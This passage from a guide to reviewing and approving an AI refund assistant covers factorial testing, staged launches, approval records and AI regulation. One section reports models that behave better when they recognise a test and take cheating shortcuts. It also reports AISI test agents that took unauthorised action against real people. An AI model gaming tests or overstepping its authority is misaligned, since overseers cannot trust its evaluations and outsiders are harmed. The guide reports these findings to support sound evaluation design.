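Testing one change at a time can miss a fault that appears only when two changes are combined. Suppose one developer gives the model two chunks of policy text instead of five to save money, and another splits the policies into shorter chunks to make search results more precise. Each tests their own change against the live version and finds no problem. The table gives made-up rates of wrong refunds for all four combinations of chunk number and chunk length.

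| | Five chunks retrieved | Two chunks retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| Long chunks | 3% | 3% |
| Short chunks | 3% | 11% |

Two long chunks still contain both the damage clause and its exception for clearance items, and five short chunks usually do too. But with two short chunks, the model often gets the clause without the exception and refunds items it shouldn't.

A test of every combination is called a full factorial design. As *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) explains, it can measure both the effect of each change and the interaction, which is the part of the combined result that the separate effects don't predict. If $Y_{00}$ is the rate with neither change, $Y_{10}$ and $Y_{01}$ the rates with one change each, and $Y_{11}$ the rate with both, then

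$$I = Y_{11} - Y_{10} - Y_{01} + Y_{00} = 11 - 3 - 3 + 3 = 8 \text{ points}.$$

The estimate of the interaction is less certain than any of the four measured rates it combines. With 200 runs per combination, its 95% interval would be roughly 2 to 14 points.

Each additional change doubles the number of combinations to test, so five changes need 32. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five agent components (planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning, and reflection, in which the model reviews its own work). On questions that required combining facts from several documents, an agent using the small model Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.233 with tools alone and 0.177 with all five components. Adding reflection to tools lowered the score by 0.072 with the small model but raised it by the same amount with the much larger Llama-3.1-70B. A team that changes its model may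 therefore need to retest components it hasn't changed.

Still, the components' separate effects explained most of the variation in Liu's main experiment. A formula without interactions explained 92% of it and predicted left-out combinations better than one that included every pairwise interaction. With Claude Haiku 4.5, all the tested combinations scored about the same. Liu measured answer quality, not safety, so the experiment could have missed rare harmful combinations. A reasonable compromise is to test most changes singly and run a two-by-two test when one component uses the other's output, as with chunk length and the number of chunks. Testing each change against everything due for release, as well as the live version, would also have caught the retailer's problem.

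### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better during the test than with customers. Many models can recognise tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models and found that the internal activity of all six differed between test prompts and ordinary ones. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models had nearly caught up with American ones within a few months.

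Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they stated that they were being tested. However, in peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), one of the newest models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, behaved differently when told it was being tested. Given a task designed to tempt it into cheating, it took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark. The previous version, Fable 5.1, took a shortcut in 57% and 53% of runs respectively. The author calls these results, from a couple of days' work, very tentative.

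Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2 suggest that the effect of test awareness isn't confined to one task. In 43% of the audit transcripts, the model's awareness of a test appeared to influence a choice it made, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. As cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company says little about how much the behaviour changed or in which direction. Reading the model's reasoning won't reliably show this, since models don't always mention that they suspect a test.

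The retailer can make its tests harder to recognise by removing obvious clues, such as a customer called "Test User" with order number 12345. Inconsistent tool responses can also be a clue, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). The team can also run the same 200 cases with and without a line stating that this is a test. If the line reduces wrong refunds, the assistant's behaviour depends on whether it recognises a test, and good test results deserve less trust. Finding no difference is only mildly reassuring, because the model may have recognised the test both times.

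Realistic tests still have to be isolated from the real world. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that agents in a routine cyber security test had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, such tests run with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. The refund assistant's test payment system should look exactly like the live one to the model but hold no credentials that could move money. Agents may also cheat on the test. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes AISI tests in which all five models tried shortcuts or prohibited actions to complete cyber security tasks. Counting those runs as successes inflates the pass rate, which is another reason to grade traces.

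### What a staged launch can show

Even a realistic test uses requests that someone at the retailer selected or invented. In a staged launch, the assistant handles a small share of real requests first and more as evidence accumulates. The team can begin with a shadow stage, in which the assistant processes live requests but staff's decisions are the ones carried out. Comparing the assistant's decisions with theirs reveals kinds of request that the test set lacked, at no risk to customers. The shadow stage doesn't show how customers respond to the assistant's replies, for example by arguing or changing their story.

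In the next stage, the assistant might handle 5% of refund requests, with the low caps already described. These requests are chosen at random because staff would probably pick easy ones. Random selection also lets the team compare fairly whether the assistant pays more wrong refunds than staff do. At 500 requests a day, the assistant would handle 25, and staff can check all 25 in about 75 minutes. After 12 days, they will have checked 300. If they find no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is about 1%, this time for real requests.

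Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum levels of consistency and safety for moving an agent from a pilot to full use. The team should choose these minimums before the stage begins, along with the result that would end it. A team that checks the figures every morning and expands use on the first good day will sometimes expand because of luck. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* recommends a confidence sequence, a running interval that stays valid however often the team checks it.

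Monitoring has to continue once the system runs at full volume and staff can no longer check everything. Automatic alerts find only the problems that someone thought to look for, so staff should also keep checking 25 random refunds a day against the original order and the current policy. With this sample, they would catch a change that affects 5% of refunds within two days about 92% of the time, even if every health check passes. They would miss a change that affects 0.5% of refunds for a whole week about 42% of the time, unless customers complained.

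Rare failures also take a long time to appear in live use. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 requests would appear about once every 400 days at 25 requests a day, and once every 20 days at full volume. Attackers may wait until the caps are high enough to make an attack worthwhile, so a pilot without attacks isn't evidence that the assistant can resist them. A pilot in February also includes few of the gift returns that arrive after Christmas, when requests peak and staff have the least time to check them.

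## The decision, its record and when it lapses

Even a small staged launch needs someone's permission. The reviewer now has a permission table, several hazard tables, test results and a safety case with gaps in it, which is more than the director of customer operations will read. The reviewer still has to turn this material into a decision that staff can act on and that someone who wasn't there can check a year later.

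### From findings to a decision

A blocking finding stops the launch until the team fixes the problem. A condition lets the launch go ahead while a named person fixes the problem by a set date. An accepted risk is a problem the team leaves in place because a named person has judged it worth bearing. If the team can't resolve a blocking finding without redesigning the system, the owner refuses the system.

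The reviewer can sort the findings by how much harm each problem could do before someone stops it, and whether anyone could undo that harm. The original order lookup could read every customer's orders. Nobody can take back a disclosure, so this finding blocks the launch. A double refund can happen when a customer also phones, but it costs only the price of an item, and a single desk can handle all refund calls during a small pilot, so a condition on the launch is enough. Some customers will lie about a cracked lid whatever the retailer builds, and the retailer already bears that risk with human staff.

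A condition also needs a test that shows when the work is finished, and a consequence for missing the due date. The most reliable consequence is one that code enforces. IMDA describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong. The agent's authority covers one month at a time. Before each payroll, the human resources director issues a new credential that lists the employee records the agent may use and caps the total transfer. The system blocks any action outside those limits. The retailer's refund tool could similarly use a credential that expires on a condition's due date, so that refunds stop if the condition is forgotten.

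The person who accepts a risk should be someone who would bear the loss. The director's budget pays for wrong refunds, so the director can accept a few of those. The director is badly placed to accept the risk that one customer's address reaches another, because the customer would bear that harm and the law may not allow the retailer to accept it. IMDA advises organisations to decide whether the risk remaining after all safeguards is tolerable, but it doesn't say who should decide. If the record states only that "the business" accepted a risk, no particular person has a reason to review it. Accepted risks also add up. Ten of them at £200 a week each cost more than £100,000 a year, so the owner should see the total as well as each entry.

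### A specimen record

The record should fit on one page, with the detailed tables attached. This example is for the stricter design of the refund assistant. A real record would give people's names as well as their job titles.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Refund assistant 1.3; component inventory of 8 January 2027 |
| Decision | Approved with conditions, 11 January 2027 |
| Permitted use | A random 5% of refund requests in the web chat, from logged-in UK customers |
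| Limits in code | £50 per refund; £1,500 a day; 24 hours in which staff can cancel |
| Blocking findings, now closed | Order lookup could read every customer's orders (retested 6 January). A claim for one item could refund the whole order (retested 7 January) |
| Condition 1 | The refund tool and the phone staff reserve items in one shared record. Owner: head of payments. Due: 29 January, or the refund credential expires. Until then, one desk handles all phone refunds |
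| Condition 2 | Staff check every pilot refund before the 24 hours are up. Owner: customer service manager. If they miss a day, the refund tool pauses |
| Accepted risk | Customers may lie about damage. Cost: about £210 a week if one £30 refund a day is undeserved. Accepted by the director of customer operations until 30 April |
| Evidence | No wrong refunds in 300 varied test runs; all 50 requests that relied on a withdrawn clause blocked; the daily total survived a restart |
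| Not tested | Christmas volumes; messages in Welsh |
| Stop rule | One disclosure of another customer's data, or three wrong refunds in a week. The duty manager can switch off the refund tool at any hour |
| Disagreement | The reviewer advised two weeks of shadow running; the owner chose one |
| Lapses | 30 April 2027, or earlier if a change needs a full review |
| Signed | Reviewer: security architect. Owner: director of customer operations |

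The daily limit is £1,500 because the pilot handles about 25 requests a day, and 25 refunds of £50 come to £1,250, which leaves a little room for busy days. The £25,000 total planned for full use would hardly limit a pilot of this size. With the £50 cap, the customer with the £64 kettle still has to wait for a member of staff.

Teams tend to leave out the entries on missing tests and on disagreement because both look like weaknesses, but these entries are useful when something goes wrong. If the assistant fails in December, an investigator can see at once that nobody had tested Christmas volumes and that the approval should have ended in April.

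### Independence and the authority to stop a launch

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) identifies four responsibilities that developers of the most advanced models must assign: risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance. A retailer can divide responsibility the same way, although the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI isn't written for retailers. The director of customer operations owns the risk, and the team that watches the payment figures provides support and monitoring. The reviewer provides assurance, which means judging independently whether the controls work. A board committee oversees all three.

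The Code also requires developers to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. The retailer's reviewer most needs access to the traces and a test copy of the system, because without them the reviewer would have to rely on the building team's slides. The reviewer also shouldn't report to the manager who promised the launch date.

A reviewer with a veto may refuse too often, because they get the blame for a bad launch but no credit for a useful one. A reviewer who can only advise is easy to overrule in the last week of a project. A reasonable compromise is that a blocking finding stops the launch by default and only the owner's superior can override it, in writing, with reasons that go into the record. After launch, any duty manager should be able to switch off the refund tool, but only the owner should be able to switch it back on.

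### What official texts require of the whole system

Singapore, the EU and the US each have a text on how the parts of an AI system fit together. None of these texts currently requires the retailer to hold an architecture review.

Singapore's framework for agentic AI is the most practical. IMDA published the first version in January 2026 and version 1.5 in May. It recommends testing whole workflows as well as final outputs, and testing agents both individually and together. It also treats a system's complexity as a risk in itself, because the parts can interact in unexpected ways. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the digital ministry's launch statement, presents the framework as guidance, and Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* groups it with the country's other non-binding frameworks.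 In the framework's illustration of who does what, the product team tests the agent before launch and the cybersecurity team models threats. Nobody is assigned to judge the whole system, so a company could follow the illustration and still lack an architecture reviewer.

The EU AI Act is binding law, but its detailed documentation rules cover only high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The European Commission's *Annex IV*, from its online edition of the Act, lists the documents that the provider of such a system must have. Several of them concern the whole system:

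- a description of the architecture that explains how software components build on or feed into each other
- an account of how the system interacts with other software, including other AI systems
- the trade-offs made in meeting the Act's requirements
- changes that the provider has planned in advance, and how the system will stay compliant after them
- test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible
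- changes made over the system's life

A data-flow diagram, a record of trade-offs and a dated approval would cover much of this. But an accurate description of a bad architecture still satisfies the item on architecture. The Act's separate requirements, such as those on risk management and human oversight, are meant to make the system itself acceptable.

According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, these rules do not apply until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment and education, and until 2 August 2028 for those embedded in regulated products. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the amendments setting these dates have been in force since 27 July 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that technical standards and national authorities were both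 late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected.

The refund assistant is probably not high-risk, even if the retailer opens its Irish shop. It would become high-risk if the human resources department used the same system to rank job applicants. Dividing the ranking among several agents would probably not avoid the rules. Arthur Cox, a law firm, reports that draft Commission guidelines cover interconnected and agentic systems whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose.

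The US text is the least finished. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is writing control overlays. Its *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes these as fully specified sets of security controls, adapted from a general baseline. NIST plans separate overlays for single-agent and multi-agent systems. It renamed the project's page *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* on 20 October 2026, after an executive order required federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The only draft on the page is an outline from January for predictive AI, so a reviewer has no overlay to apply to agents yet.

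The finished overlays will focus on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, so they may help more with hostile tickets than with a policy that the legal department forgot to withdraw. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes that NIST's work on agents isn't binding, but that its frameworks often shape purchasing requirements and what regulators expect. The retailer may therefore first encounter the overlays in a supplier's contract.

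### Which changes end an approval

The specimen approval covers version 1.3 of the assistant, and the team will want to change something within a week. Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system that undergoes a "substantial modification" needs a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the system's intended purpose (Schnurr, 2026, *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*).

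The table lists a proposed test for each of six common changes and compares the retailer's position with that of a high-risk system. The last column is based on Schnurr's analysis, and official guidelines may set different boundaries.

| Change | Test before release | Substantial modification, if the system were high-risk? |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Run the fixed cases on both versions, and harmful requests with the tools attached | Possibly, if accuracy shifts significantly and the first assessment didn't cover such a swap |
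| Rebuilt index | Code runs 100 fixed searches and checks that the right clauses still come up | Unclear; fresh text of the same kind is close to routine maintenance, a new data source less so |
| Edited prompt | Run all the fixed cases, including legitimate requests | Possibly, if the edit unlocks new capabilities |
| New tool | Add a row to the permission table and check every route between the new tool and the old ones | Likely, if the tool brings new or greater risks |
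| Wider permissions | Recalculate the largest possible loss and send requests that ought to fail | Possibly, unless the first assessment planned for the increase |
| New user group | Log in as each kind of user and ask for data that only others may see | Unclear for the same purpose; likely for a different one |

A new tool, wider permissions or a new user group should void the retailer's approval and require a full review, because each changes what the system can do or who can trigger it. A fifth tool, for example, adds eight ordered pairs of tools to the twelve the reviewer has already discussed. For the other three changes, the approval can remain valid if the tests pass. A reviewer can't check an index every time it updates if it does so every 15 minutes, so the reviewer approves the rebuilding procedure and its automatic test. A new embedding model or document collection counts as a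 new design.

IMDA's example of a test for user groups comes from City Developments Limited, a Singapore property company with an internal agent that answers questions about its business. The consultancy Knovel Engineering tested the agent with seven user accounts across four subject areas. From accounts with restricted access, the testers asked increasingly indirect questions about other areas, such as a hotel's quarterly revenue, and compared the answers with those that authorised accounts received.

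When the team runs the same cases on two versions, it should look at the cases whose result changed. Suppose that 9 of 200 cases change when the retailer installs a new model, and 8 of them go from right to wrong. If the versions were equally good, each change would be as likely to go one way as the other, and the chance of at least 8 out of 9 going wrong would be

$$\frac{9 + 1}{2^9} \approx 2\%.$$

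The new model is therefore probably worse, but if both versions failed few cases to begin with, they still get more than 95% right.

IMDA suggests sorting changes by risk. Minor changes, such as refinements to a prompt, get a light review. Material ones, such as a new model or more autonomy, may need a full governance review, and critical ones may need an immediate new risk assessment. The tiers are sensible, but putting prompt edits in the lowest one is risky because Gupta and colleagues' results suggest that deleting a few safety reminders could make some models far more likely to act on a harmful request. Sorting prompt edits by their test results is safer than sorting them by their apparent size.

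The retailer's record could treat planned changes as the Act does. It could state that the cap rises from £50 to £100 once staff have checked 300 pilot refunds without finding an error. The increase then needs no new review because the owner has already decided on both the increase and the evidence required for it. Schnurr points out that providers can choose how broadly to define the first assessment. A plan that covered "improvements to the model, prompts and tools" would let an approval last indefinitely, so each planned change needs a limit and a test.

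Approvals should also expire on a fixed date, since small changes accumulate. If the team makes four minor changes a week and each has a 2% chance of introducing a fault that the tests miss, the chance of at least one such fault after 13 weeks is

$$1 - 0.98^{52} \approx 65\%.$$

Changes to human oversight can also alter a system's risk, according to Schnurr. If the retailer halves the team that checks refunds, condition 2 may fail even if the code stays the same.

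### When other companies own the parts

Schnurr describes a hospital that uses four AI systems from different vendors. The first estimates each patient's risk before surgery. The second uses that estimate when it suggests doses of anaesthetic, and the third uses it to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The fourth helps to allocate beds, based partly on the third system's output. The first vendor then releases an update that makes its estimates more accurate for elderly patients, under a change plan it declared in advance. The update alone is probably not a substantial modification. But the ward alarm, whose vendor changed nothing, was tuned to the old estimates and may now miss patients who are getting worse.

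The example is hypothetical, and how the law applies to it is unclear. For a reviewer, it means the approval has to cover the hospital's whole arrangement, and someone at the hospital has to be told about every vendor's updates. The refund assistant also depends on outside companies, for its two models and perhaps for its parcel tracking.

IMDA advises organisations to settle security, performance guarantees and data protection in the contract. It also suggests asking vendors to disclose what their agents can do and how they handle data, and to provide narrowly limited access keys, separate identities for agents, and logs of tool calls. The retailer should add some demands that protect its approval:

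- The vendor names the exact model version and doesn't replace it without notice.
- The old version stays available for at least as long as the retailer's tests take, say a month.
- The vendor reports incidents that affect the component within a set time.
- The retailer may test the component for security, including with hostile inputs.

A mid-sized retailer may not have the bargaining power to get all this from a large model developer. IMDA advises companies in this position to look for another product, build one in-house or narrow the use, for example by keeping sensitive data away from the component. The pharmaceutical company MSD narrows the use by default. An agent built into an outside vendor's software may act only within that vendor's product unless MSD decides otherwise, because the agent may not have been tested across several companies' systems.

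Public information won't fill many of the gaps. The 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 prominent agents based on public documents and correspondence with developers, found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of them and no information about third-party testing for 23. Some vendors may share more with customers under a confidentiality agreement, so a reviewer should ask before assuming that no tests exist.

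Responsibility can also pass to companies further down the supply chain. According to Schnurr, a company that turns a general-purpose chat system into a tool for ranking job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system under the Act, with the provider's obligations. It is less clear what happens when human resources staff only use a general assistant to summarise CVs, or when an agent with broad access starts doing such work on its own. Schnurr considers the Act poorly suited to the last case, because its rules are written for systems whose purpose someone chose. An architecture reviewer can reduce the uncertainty by writing down the permitted use and blocking all others in code. Schnurr's account of the unclear cases is useful, but the paper comes from a think tank, the Centre on Regulation in Europe, and had support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft,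 which would gain from a narrow definition of substantial modification.

### What companies report doing

MSD provides the clearest published example of architecture review as a formal step. It sorts agents into five levels of agency, based on factors such as their permissions, the data they can reach and how closely people oversee them. Lower-level agents go through a light process, mid-level agents get an impact assessment, and higher-level agents go to enterprise architecture review, with testing where appropriate. Before allowing the highest levels of autonomy, MSD is building a layer that enforces its policies while agents run.

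PwC Singapore divides responsibility for an application that drafts reports. A business owner answers for its use, a risk team advises on controls, a development team monitors changes to the model, and specialists check each draft. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, approved its coding agents in stages. From October 2025, only its own employees could use them, on lower-risk systems and without connecting to outside tools through MCP. Meanwhile, the agency built central logging and a process for approving tool servers. It is now extending access to other agencies and then to contractors.

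Dayos, which makes business automation software, classifies tasks instead of agents. It scored each type of IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. The agent handles 60% of requests without an engineer, including password resets. It needs an engineer's approval for 30% and may not handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes. Dayos classes all requests in the first group as fully reversible, which is debatable. A company can reset a password again, but if the first reset went to an impostor, nobody can retrieve what the impostor read. Someone audits a sample of these requests every two weeks, which could be too late to prevent this kind of harm.

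All these accounts come from the companies themselves, through IMDA's framework. They describe processes and sometimes savings, such as the $121,000 a year Dayos saves on licences, but not how many bad launches the processes prevented. Model developers have published a good deal about how they assess new models, but much less about who decides whether a complete product can launch and how often they refuse.

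### The case against a gate

At full volume, the refund assistant would handle about 425 requests a day that each take staff five minutes, saving roughly 250 hours of work a week. A month-long review would delay that saving, leaving staff with about a thousand hours of extra work whether or not the review finds anything.

Slow reviews can also make systems less safe. If each review takes two weeks and the team releases every week, the approved version is out of date by the time the review ends. The team may respond by saving up changes for one large release. If something then breaks, it is harder to tell which change to undo.

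Critics also worry that reviews will become a formality, a problem safety cases have also had. IMDA recommends tracking how often human approvers reject or modify an agent's actions, and how long they take, to detect rubber-stamping. A company can apply the same measures to its reviewers. If the last 60 reviews each took an hour and changed nothing, the reviewers are probably not examining the designs closely.

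Risk tiers address the complaint about delay, since most systems never go through the slow process. But the tiers depend on accurate scoring, and a team in a hurry has a reason to score its own system low. Someone outside the team should check a sample of the low scores.

Automated checks keep up with change better than people can. Microsoft's *The Governance Layer Every Enterprise AI Agent Needs* describes guardrails in its Foundry platform that can inspect the user's message, the agent's tool call, the tool's reply and the final output. They apply to every request, including those handled by a version that went live an hour ago. But they catch only the risks someone has configured. A guardrail against leaks of personal data wouldn't detect a refund issued under last year's policy.

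Continuous review, in which staff check random live cases, can find problems that nobody predicted, but only after they have affected a customer. This is acceptable for a mistaken £30 refund that staff can still cancel, but it is a poor way to discover that the assistant can email a customer's address to a stranger.

The objections are therefore strong against a gate for every change, but they give little reason to drop a gate for a few kinds of change. The retailer should keep a full review for new tools, new sources of text, new user groups and higher loss limits. The team might propose such changes a few times a year, and automated tests and daily samples can cover the weekly changes in between.

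### Whether reviews reduce incidents

No published study appears to compare the number of incidents in AI systems that had an architecture review with the number in similar systems that didn't. The nearest evidence is indirect. A permission table would have revealed the exposed database in the Replit incident, but that judgment is made in hindsight. The evaluation of the Luna tax assistant led to specific design changes, but their effects were not measured.

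Research on ordinary software gives the critics some support. *Accelerate* (Forsgren, Humble and Kim, 2018), a book based on surveys of software teams, reports that approval of changes by an outside manager or board was associated with slower delivery and had no correlation with the share of changes that failed. The changes were mostly routine, and the surveys can't show causation. A board that reads a description of a change is also different from a reviewer who tests permissions and traces. Still, the finding is a good reason not to assume that an extra approval makes a system safer.

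Comparing reviewed and unreviewed systems fairly would be difficult. Companies review their riskiest systems most closely, so reviewed systems might have more incidents even if the reviews work. Serious incidents are also rare. If reviews halved the share of systems with a serious incident from 10% a year to 5%, a study would need about 435 systems in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few companies have that many systems, although a regulator or an insurer might have data on enough of them.

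A company can more easily measure how many design problems its reviews find. Suppose two reviewers examine the refund assistant separately. One finds 12 problems, the other finds 10, and 8 are on both lists, so together they have found 14. If the reviewers work independently and every problem is equally easy to find, the estimated total is

$$\frac{12 \times 10}{8} = 15,$$

which suggests that they missed about one. The estimate is too low if the reviewers share a blind spot. If neither has spoken to the phone team, for instance, both will probably miss the double refund, and the close agreement between their lists will make the review look more thorough than it was.
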